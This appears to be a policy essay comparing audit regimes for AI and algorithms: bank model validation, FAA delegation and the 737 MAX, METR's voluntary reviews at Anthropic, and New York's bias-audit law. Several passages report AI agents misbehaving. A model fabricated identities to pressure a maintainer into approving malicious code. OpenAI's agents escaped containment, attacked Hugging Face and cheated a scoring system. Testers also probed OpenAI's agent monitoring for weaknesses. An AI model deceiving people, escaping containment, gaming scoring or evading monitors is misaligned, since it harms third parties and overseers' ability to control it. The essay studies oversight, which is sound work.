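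This light oversight makes sense if a bank loses money when its models are wrong, because the bank then has a reason to look for errors. That assumption is fair for a model that predicts defaults, but weaker when the errors mainly hurt customers. A model that wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from one small town loses the bank very little money but does those borrowers a lot of harm. Fair-lending law covers some of these cases, but the model risk guidance is about financial harm.

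### A credit model that drifts

Suppose a bank called Tarnbrook, with $60 billion in assets, builds a model to estimate the chance that a borrower will default within a year. The builders record the model's purpose (personal loans to branch customers), training data and known limits in the bank's model inventory.

A validator from the risk department then questions the builders' choices and runs the model on 10,000 newer loans that the builders had not used. The model predicts 300 defaults, and 310 borrowers had defaulted. She approves it for branch customers on the condition that she reviews it again if defaults ever exceed the prediction by more than 20 percent.

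The next year, Tarnbrook starts taking applications through a price-comparison website. Within three months, these applicants make up a quarter of new loans. Anyone monitoring the model's inputs could see this immediately, and the agencies advise extra analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. But nobody at Tarnbrook acts, because the default figures still look normal and will for months, since borrowers take time to default.

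A year later, the results for 20,000 loans are in:

| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch customers | 15,000 | 450 | 450 |
| Website customers | 5,000 | 150 | 450 |
| Total | 20,000 | 600 | 900 |

Defaults are 50 percent above the prediction, so the model goes back to the validator. She sees from the breakdown that it still works for the people it was built for but underestimates the default risk of website customers by a factor of three. As a stopgap, the bank triples the estimated risk for those customers. The builders retrain the model with website loans included, and the validator tests the new version on website loans they kept out of the training data. She then approves it for both groups and updates the inventory.

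Tarnbrook's process worked as designed, but it triggered a review only after a year and 300 unexpected defaults. A limit on changes in the type of applicant would have triggered the review much earlier.

### Aviation: company staff who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an aircraft before airlines can fly it. It delegates much of this work to the manufacturer's employees, who are still paid by the company but act for the FAA when they check that a design meets the rules. The agency keeps some decisions for itself and supervises the rest. Most aviation authorities delegate in a similar way, because they would struggle to hire the experts they need.

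The Boeing 737 MAX exposed the weaknesses of this arrangement. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, new flight control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, concluded that extensive delegation is not in itself unsafe if the regulator stays properly involved. In this case, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's planned checks were adequate. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience with key technology on the aircraft.

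The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, focuses on the delegated employees. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated and found the result "catastrophic", while federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four delegated employees knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The staff accept that not every failure to report that they documented broke a rule.

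The rules on changes to existing aircraft also contributed. The MAX was a variation on a design that the FAA first certified in 1967, and a manufacturer doesn't have to reassess parts that a change leaves unaffected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this procedure handled separate changes well but missed their combined effects. During certification, Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds but did not update all the safety documents to match. Hours after approving that redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

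The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process in certifying the 737 MAX. Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House Transportation Committee, called the aircraft "compliant and not safe", Good Morning America reported. An audit of the certification that checked only compliance might well have passed it.

An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended delegation, warning that radical changes could undermine "the collaboration and expertise" behind the current system, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The safety record partly supports this view, since only one passenger had been killed on American airlines in more than ten years when the international review reported. But that record doesn't separate the effect of delegation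 from the effects of pilot training, maintenance and other safety measures.

The FAA has since tried a useful way to check a delegated inspector, by taking turns with it and comparing their findings. Each finished plane must be certified as fit to fly, separately from the approval of its design. The FAA took that job away from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing did the job in alternate weeks, and their findings were similar. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA therefore let Boeing certify all of these planes again in July 2026.

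A supervisor of AI auditors could copy this method cheaply. But it is not a very strict test, because Boeing knew about the comparison and the two sides inspected different planes. It also checks how well Boeing builds each plane, so it could have missed the fault in MCAS, which was in the design. The inspector general's office still lists its recommendation to update the rule on changed designs as open.

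### The three designs compared

| Field | Who tests | Against what requirement | When | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | The manufacturer; the FDA reviews the evidence | Equivalence to an existing device, or reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Before sale, with incident reports afterwards | A significant change outside an approved plan |
| Bank models | The builders, then the bank's validators; examiners can review the process | The model's purpose and the bank's own performance limits | Usually before first use, then continuously | Poor results, changed data or a new use, depending on the bank's policy |
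| Aircraft | The manufacturer, some of whose staff approve work for the FAA | Federal design rules | Before design approval, and again for each finished plane | A design change, mainly for the parts it affects |

These systems all rely mainly on a regulator that can stop a sale, punish a bank or ground a fleet, rather than on a third-party auditor. Banks have the most freedom to set their own requirements, so a bank could make validation easier by choosing loose limits, much as Norvale did with its safety policy.

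### When the supplier changes the model

All three designs work best when the company under review controls its product and knows when it changes, which may not be true of a company that builds on a general-purpose model.

Suppose Tarnbrook rents a language model to read applicants' bank statements and sort their income into wages, benefits and gifts. The results feed into its credit model. The supplier then updates the language model, and the new version counts regular transfers from parents as wages. Some applicants now look better paid than they are, so the credit model underestimates their risk. Tarnbrook has changed nothing, its inventory looks the same, and the extra defaults may take a year to appear.

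The bank can partly protect itself by insisting on a fixed version of the language model for as long as the supplier offers one. It can also keep 1,000 bank statements with known answers and test every new version on them before switching. This would catch the error with the parents' transfers if the sample included enough of them, but not a fault that nobody thought to test for.

A full validation is much harder. The bank agencies recognise that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, but still advise banks to understand how a model they buy works and what data went into it. A bank can't do that in any depth for a language model whose developer keeps its training data secret.

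The agencies also left generative and agentic AI out of the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank has to work out suitable controls for itself. The guidance therefore covers Tarnbrook's credit model but not the language model that feeds it. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including these newer kinds.

Medical device makers have a similar problem with change plans. The chatbot start-up cannot describe its supplier's next update in advance, let alone assess its effect on patients. It could promise to test each new version on a fixed set of medical questions before adopting it, but the FDA would have to decide whether that is specific enough. The chatbot's intended use is also harder to enforce than the tumour model's, because patients can type whatever they like.

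### A trial of outside assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, first released in January 2026 by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a method that outside assessors could use in any sector and reports a small trial of it. An assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people affected by the system, and collects its data, code and documents. The assessor then scores each stage of the work, from the decision to use AI to monitoring after launch, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Each stage gets one score for how people did the work and another for the result.

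The researchers tried the method on two systems. They interviewed four employees of a large private firm about a tool for labelling business documents, and seven people at a public agency about a tool for allocating housing assistance. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions.

The interviews revealed problems that an accuracy test would miss. The firm had built its labelling tool largely because the business wanted to show it was doing something with AI, and there was little evidence that the project was feasible. One of the tool's designers described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an employee who would use the tool wanted to know how it affected people downstream but had no way to find out.

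The evidence is thin, however. The firm had already withdrawn its tool and the agency was still testing its own, so neither was in routine use. The researchers were trying out their own method, which they had partly developed on the first system. They did not examine any data, performance records or documentation, although the method requires them. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* includes a grade for "inadequate access", which might have applied to its own trials. Nobody has yet checked whether two assessors would give the same scores, or whether systems improve after an assessment. NIST and the accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, helped to fund the work.

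The experts mostly thought the method was sound, but one found it less applicable to general-purpose AI and another found it too high-level. A lawyer at a car company couldn't "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Three of the six suggested that a version for each sector would make companies more willing. These versions would need regular updates. The researchers give SR 11-7 as an example of a rule that assessors should check, but the bank agencies had withdrawn it before the paper appeared at a conference in June.

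### Should sector regulators do the job?

The best argument for leaving audits to sector regulators is that they already know how to recognise failure. The FDA can compare a model's missed tumours with those of existing devices, and a bank examiner knows what a normal default rate is. They can also hold AI to the same standard as whatever it replaces, which seems right, since a borrower doesn't care whether a neural network or a simple formula wrongly turned her down. They have staff, legal powers and records of past incidents, which a new AI auditor would need years to build up. In the meantime, companies might have to satisfy two authorities with conflicting demands. The EU partly follows this reasoning by leaving AI in medical devices to the assessors who already check those devices.

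The main objection is that no sector regulator is responsible for the underlying model. The FDA would examine the chatbot and bank supervisors would examine Tarnbrook's lending, even if both products used the same language model. If an update made that model more likely to invent facts, the hospital and the bank might each discover the problem separately, or each assume that the developer had checked. Some dangers also fall outside every sector, such as someone asking a model for help with a biological weapon.

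Sector regulators sometimes have authority over suppliers to the firms they regulate. American bank supervisors, for instance, have legal power to examine some companies that provide services to banks. But the supervisors would be looking at risks to banks, and it would be wasteful for every regulator to investigate the same model for its own purposes.

Aviation regulation handles this better. The FAA approves an engine design separately from the aircraft, and the aircraft maker must then show that the two are safe together. One body could likewise examine general-purpose AI models and warn sector regulators about significant updates, while those regulators judged the products built on the models. Both checks would be necessary, as the 737 MAX illustrates. Its new engines were larger than the old ones and sat differently on the aircraft, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing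 added flight-control software called MCAS to compensate, and inspecting the engines alone would not have revealed the danger.

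## What do voluntary audits deliver?

No American regulator approves general-purpose models the way the FAA approves aircraft engines. Outsiders have mostly examined these models with the developers' consent, and some people think such examinations should remain voluntary for now.

### The case for leaving it voluntary

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluation organisation METR, thinks people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" as if the science were further along than it is. She points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on a safety benchmark may only mean that the model was trained to do well on that benchmark. Companies' claims about safety are also too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outsiders to work like scientists, forming hypotheses and gathering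 evidence. Cotra expects the industry to need enforced common standards eventually, but her account of the science is probably the best reason to delay mandates.

A law written too early could preserve a bad test. If a legislature had copied Norvale's 200 questions into law in 2024, every developer would now be running them, and fixing the problem with refusals would have to wait for an amendment. Bank supervisors took 15 years to replace SR 11-7, and AI tests go out of date much faster.

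Supporters can also argue that a company shows more to auditors it invites. For example, it can let them interview staff, which the Illinois act does not clearly require.

Companies have their own reasons to volunteer for audits, since customers and insurers may favour audited products. Anthropic gives another reason in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

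If this is right, voluntary arrangements should already be giving outsiders good access and the public useful findings.

### Testing by governments

CAISI, the part of NIST that tests advanced models, has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models before release. The tests focus on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute runs similar tests. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint results, which they described as preliminary, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

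Such tests can reveal serious misbehaviour. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes in a list of related reports that, during a test by the UK institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but the maintainer had not volunteered for the test, so outside testers need containment rules of their own.

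On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to formalize early government access to AI models. Developers may give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days, but the White House postponed the signing over fears for American competitiveness. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and decide which models count as "covered".

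The order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless describes significant institutional machinery behind the voluntary form. Congress could later make the review compulsory without building it from nothing. A classified benchmark is of little use to customers, though, because they can't see the questions and may never see the scores.

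### Standards tied to insurance

Private arrangements go beyond national security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, treats third-party assessment as a complement to developers' own testing. An outsider can confirm a developer's results or bring expertise that the developer lacks.

AIUC-1 is a standard for companies that sell AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, launched it in 2025. To get a certificate, a company has its safeguards audited and its agent tested repeatedly. The results help an insurer decide whether to cover the company.

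An insurer loses money if a bad agent passes, so it has a reason to demand better tests, while a certifier paid by the client may not. But the insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. If a policy pays at most $10 million, a $1 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $10 million one, so it gains nothing extra from preventing the larger disaster. This fits the view of Brundage and colleagues that insurance works best for everyday risks. The best evidence for certification would be that certified companies make fewer claims than similar uncertified ones, but the market has had little time to produce those figures.

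### METR inside Anthropic

The most detailed voluntary check so far examined whether AI is speeding up AI research. If models help to build their successors, AI abilities could grow faster than anyone can assess the risks. METR studied this question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and saw data on training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

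According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR got better access than it had expected. This access included benchmark scores for unreleased models, but METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try those models itself. In Shlegeris's terms, METR was mainly analysing evidence that Anthropic had generated.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

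The public part of the evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. METR calculated that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, such as a different spread of task difficulty, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

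METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress at the old pace in one year, AI would be responsible for roughly 0.8 of the extra year. Staff polled on the company's chat system thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to treat that as very loose evidence, because an experiment that takes minutes to write may still wait days for computing power.

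Readers can check only some of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and did so for a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The published version omits key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the assessment's most important finding, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

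Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on similar grounds. The defence is stronger here than it would be for most safety evidence, because publishing methods for faster AI research could spread the acceleration that people are worried about.

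It doesn't explain why officials shouldn't see the evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, and urges Congress to subpoena the rest. The Illinois law wouldn't solve this problem, because state officials there also receive redacted copies.

### How METR judged Anthropic's own report

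METR also reviewed part of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. This review was closer to an audit than the study of speed was, because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold to compare the evidence with. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of that progress.

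In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also had access to the private version, where, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

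METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. An auditor with only the public report could not have compared the two versions. This is good evidence that voluntary access can produce important findings.

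In a similar review in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but thought the evidence in the report didn't establish it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to revise the public text.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on the study or seen the redacted evidence, read METR's public findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR's work may have contributed to the change. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, and companies that mislead investors can be sued, so the change can't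 be attributed to voluntary auditing alone.

### What the Hugging Face incident showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach, that its agents were responsible.

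METR, an outside evaluator, had already examined one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *Updates* dates the summary of that evaluation to 26 June. The other model, which led the attack, was an internal research prototype. A review before public release, like the one in the executive order, may never cover such a prototype. The failure also lay largely in OpenAI's containment and monitoring, which a test of the model alone doesn't examine.

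Outsiders can also test monitoring. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several weaknesses. Their test covered the system as it stood up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this. An earlier exercise at Anthropic also found new weaknesses, and METR published those results in March, months before the incident.

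After the attack, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. The investigators found that the agents could already produce answers by cheating and were mainly trying to learn how to make the scoring system accept them. This was a useful correction to the many reports that had described the agents as looking for answers to a test. It depended on about 1,300 transcripts that only OpenAI could provide.

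METR had published a list of what a proper investigation needs, which included running the models involved and reproducing their behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, the investigators got transcripts and spoke with staff but couldn't run the model.

### Who controls the terms

| Arrangement | Who set the scope | Time | What limited publication | If the developer declined |
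|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | METR, in a process designed to keep companies on board | One-month assessment window | Companies could redact or anonymise their own information | It could leave silently |
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI limited the dates | Six days on site | OpenAI could redact | No investigation |
| METR's study of Anthropic | METR chose the methods; Anthropic could refuse requests | Eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact | METR could disclose a dropped check |
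| June 2026 executive order | Government agencies | Up to 30 days before release | The benchmark is classified | No licence or clearance at stake |

The companies' control over scope limited what auditors examined. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked the investigators of the Hugging Face incident to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators' own report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the range as 26 June to 13 July. Both ranges leave out the week in which OpenAI failed to notice what its agents had done.

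Wijk and colleagues wrote that, apart from what they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. In September, Senator Josh Hawley wrote that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the incident, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* reports. These statements may seem to conflict because the investigators were studying the agents' behaviour, whereas Hawley's subcommittee was examining the company's response.

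A short time limit matters less when the question is narrow. Thirty days may be enough to run a fixed benchmark, but METR needed eleven weeks for one broad question about one company, and still ended with a range from 1.3 to 3.

Publication terms have improved. Some earlier agreements required METR to submit evaluation reports for a company's approval, but the pilot did not. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pressure that remains. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though a hospital choosing between two developers would want them. Cotra argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible, partly so that readers can judge the evaluators and spot those that are too friendly to the companies.

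Voluntary auditing is weakest when a developer refuses to cooperate. Any company in the pilot could have left without a public explanation, so readers can't tell whether a fifth developer started and dropped out. The developers with the worst practices have the most reason to drop out. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

### Did voluntary work build the skills for a mandate?

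Defenders of voluntary audits can argue that if audits had been mandatory in 2023, almost nobody would have been able to do them. METR became an independent organisation only that year. When it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in October 2025, it warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them. A year later, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR had also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

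The reply is convincing as a historical account. In 2028, Illinois will require auditors with "demonstrated competence", and most of them will have learned the job on voluntary projects.

There may still be too few specialists. The Anthropic study took about 27 weeks of one person's work. Suppose four companies fell into the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, each needed two assessments a year, and each assessment involved ten questions that took as much work as that study. The assessments would occupy nearly 50 full-time specialists. This very rough estimate suggests a shortage that a few years of training could fix.

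The worry about freezing bad methods also applies less to a mandate like the Illinois act, which leaves the methods to "best practices". Auditors can improve their tests without a change in the law. They would also have a legal right to the evidence. When Anthropic dropped the check on its computing power, METR could do little except report it. A developer that withheld the same figures from an Illinois auditor would risk a fine if the auditor needed them to judge compliance.

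## What happened when audits of algorithms became compulsory?

Voluntary audits cover only the companies that agree to them, and a company that expects a bad result has good reason to refuse, even if test methods improve.

Customers can't infer much from an AI company's silence, because the company may be saving money or protecting trade secrets. If silence had no innocent explanation, customers could solve the problem by assuming the worst of any company that stayed silent. The second-worst company would then publish its results so that nobody mistook it for the worst, the third-worst would follow, and soon almost everyone would publish.

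Unaudited claims are also hard to compare. Two vendors can both advertise a "fair" hiring tool even if one tested its tool on real applicants and the other on invented CVs. A mandate can make both use the same measure, and it stops companies from saving money by skipping a check that their more careful competitors pay for.

Two mandates have been in force long enough to test this argument. One covers hiring software in New York City and the other covers the largest online platforms in the European Union.

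### New York's bias audits

New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms when Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The law covers software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

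The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. The auditor takes the share of a group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the most-selected group. Suppose a retailer called Brackwell uses a tool to choose whom to interview:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 96 | 48% | 0.96 |
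| Black men | 100 | 46 | 46% | 0.92 |
| Black women | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.72 |

The ratio for Black women is 36 percent divided by 50 percent, or 0.72. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and falling below the threshold doesn't prove discrimination.

An auditor who checked sex and race only separately would miss Brackwell's problem, because the ratio is 0.90 for all women and 0.84 for all Black applicants. The law therefore requires figures for sex, race and the two combined.

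Brackwell complies with Local Law 144 by publishing its ratio of 0.72. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't ban tools that fall below one, although other discrimination laws still apply. The idea was that job seekers would avoid biased employers, and employers would buy fairer tools to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits.

Some tools score each candidate and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

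### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for the required documents as job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs. About a third of the employers had no New York vacancies at the time. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers emailed to applicants. But before drawing the sample, the researchers had added to the pool employers whose audits they already knew about, which probably raised the count.

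The low numbers do not prove that most employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose Brackwell gives the tool's score 40 percent of the weight in its decisions, and the CV and a written test 30 percent each, so the law covers the tool. A competitor uses the same tool but gives the score 30 percent and the other two 35 percent each. The competitor needs no audit, provided it never uses the score to overrule the rest. Outsiders can't tell whether the competitor is exempt or has ignored the law, since its website has no audit in either case.

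Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer with no visible audit may not use a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided it is exempt. It may also be waiting for an auditor, have put the report where nobody can find it, or have paid for an audit and hidden the result. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and the researchers had no power to check.

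Some employers probably did hide results. Almost all of the 386 impact ratios in the reports from this search were above 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

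Withholding audit results can be a rational choice, because the highest penalty for one continuing violation is about $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.72 could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

### What the published audits contain

A later and larger collection of audits is less favourable to the tools. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53 percent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This result and that of Wright and colleagues can both be right, because Wright and colleagues counted single ratios rather than whole audits, which each contain many. The mandate therefore did make some unfavourable figures public, which counts in its favour.

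The audits were poor, though. When an employer has too little data from real use, the law allows "test data" instead, and 16 percent of the reports relied on it. In some of these audits, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores are about equal across groups, so such an audit reveals nothing about the real tool.

Employers may also pool their data with that of other users of the same tool. Brackwell could post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

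Missing answers are a more common problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and auditors leave these people out of the ratios. Suppose another 40 people applied to Brackwell without giving their race or sex. If all 40 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.70. If the tool selected them all, Black applicants would become the most-selected group, with a ratio of 1.00.

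Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the blank forms are unlikely to come from a single group. When they instead assumed that the blanks were spread across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28 percent.

Auditors interpreted even this simple formula differently. In 54 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the auditor divides by the highest rate. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Access and evidence are hard to get when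 the employer rents the tool and the vendor keeps the model and its training data.

### An enforcement system that waited for complaints

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Staff interviewed officials, called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints and rechecked the department's review of 32 companies.

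DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt (writing for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits) report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period, according to Hoodline (2026).

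A working hotline might not have helped much. A rejected candidate can complain about a missing audit only if she knows that software assessed her, and an employer that ignores the law is unlikely to have told her.

The department had found one problem among the 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. One company can account for several violations, and nobody has tested them in court, so the count doesn't show how many companies broke the law. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the department didn't know what to look for. It had access to technical experts at another city agency but hardly used them. All 32 companies had published audits, so neither review could identify employers that should have published one and didn't.

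The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and another in part. But it declined to investigate why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, so it has little basis for saying that violations are rare.

Enforcement may now be improving. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money, more staff and a research division. It lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities. The law was barely enforced in the period on record, which runs to mid-2025, so it might achieve more under him.

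Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers stopped using the tools in response to the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether this helps candidates, because human recruiters can be biased too, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure their impact ratios.

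Connecticut based its law partly on New York's, and it takes effect in October 2027. The Connecticut law requires employers to notify candidates but does not require bias audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is much clearer about who needs an audit. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors have mostly been accounting and consulting firms.

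These services use algorithms to recommend posts and detect illegal ones, but the audits cover much more than algorithms, including how a platform handles complaints, labels advertising and protects children. A platform that gets anything other than a positive opinion also gets recommendations, and must publish what it will do about them or explain why it won't follow them.

All 19 services in the first round published reports in late 2024. Auditors had checked the services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*, and KPMG counts adverse or qualified opinions for 18 of the 19. So auditors were willing to criticise the companies that paid them. But a platform can receive a qualified opinion for failing a few obligations while meeting most of them, so this count is a poor measure of how serious the failures were.

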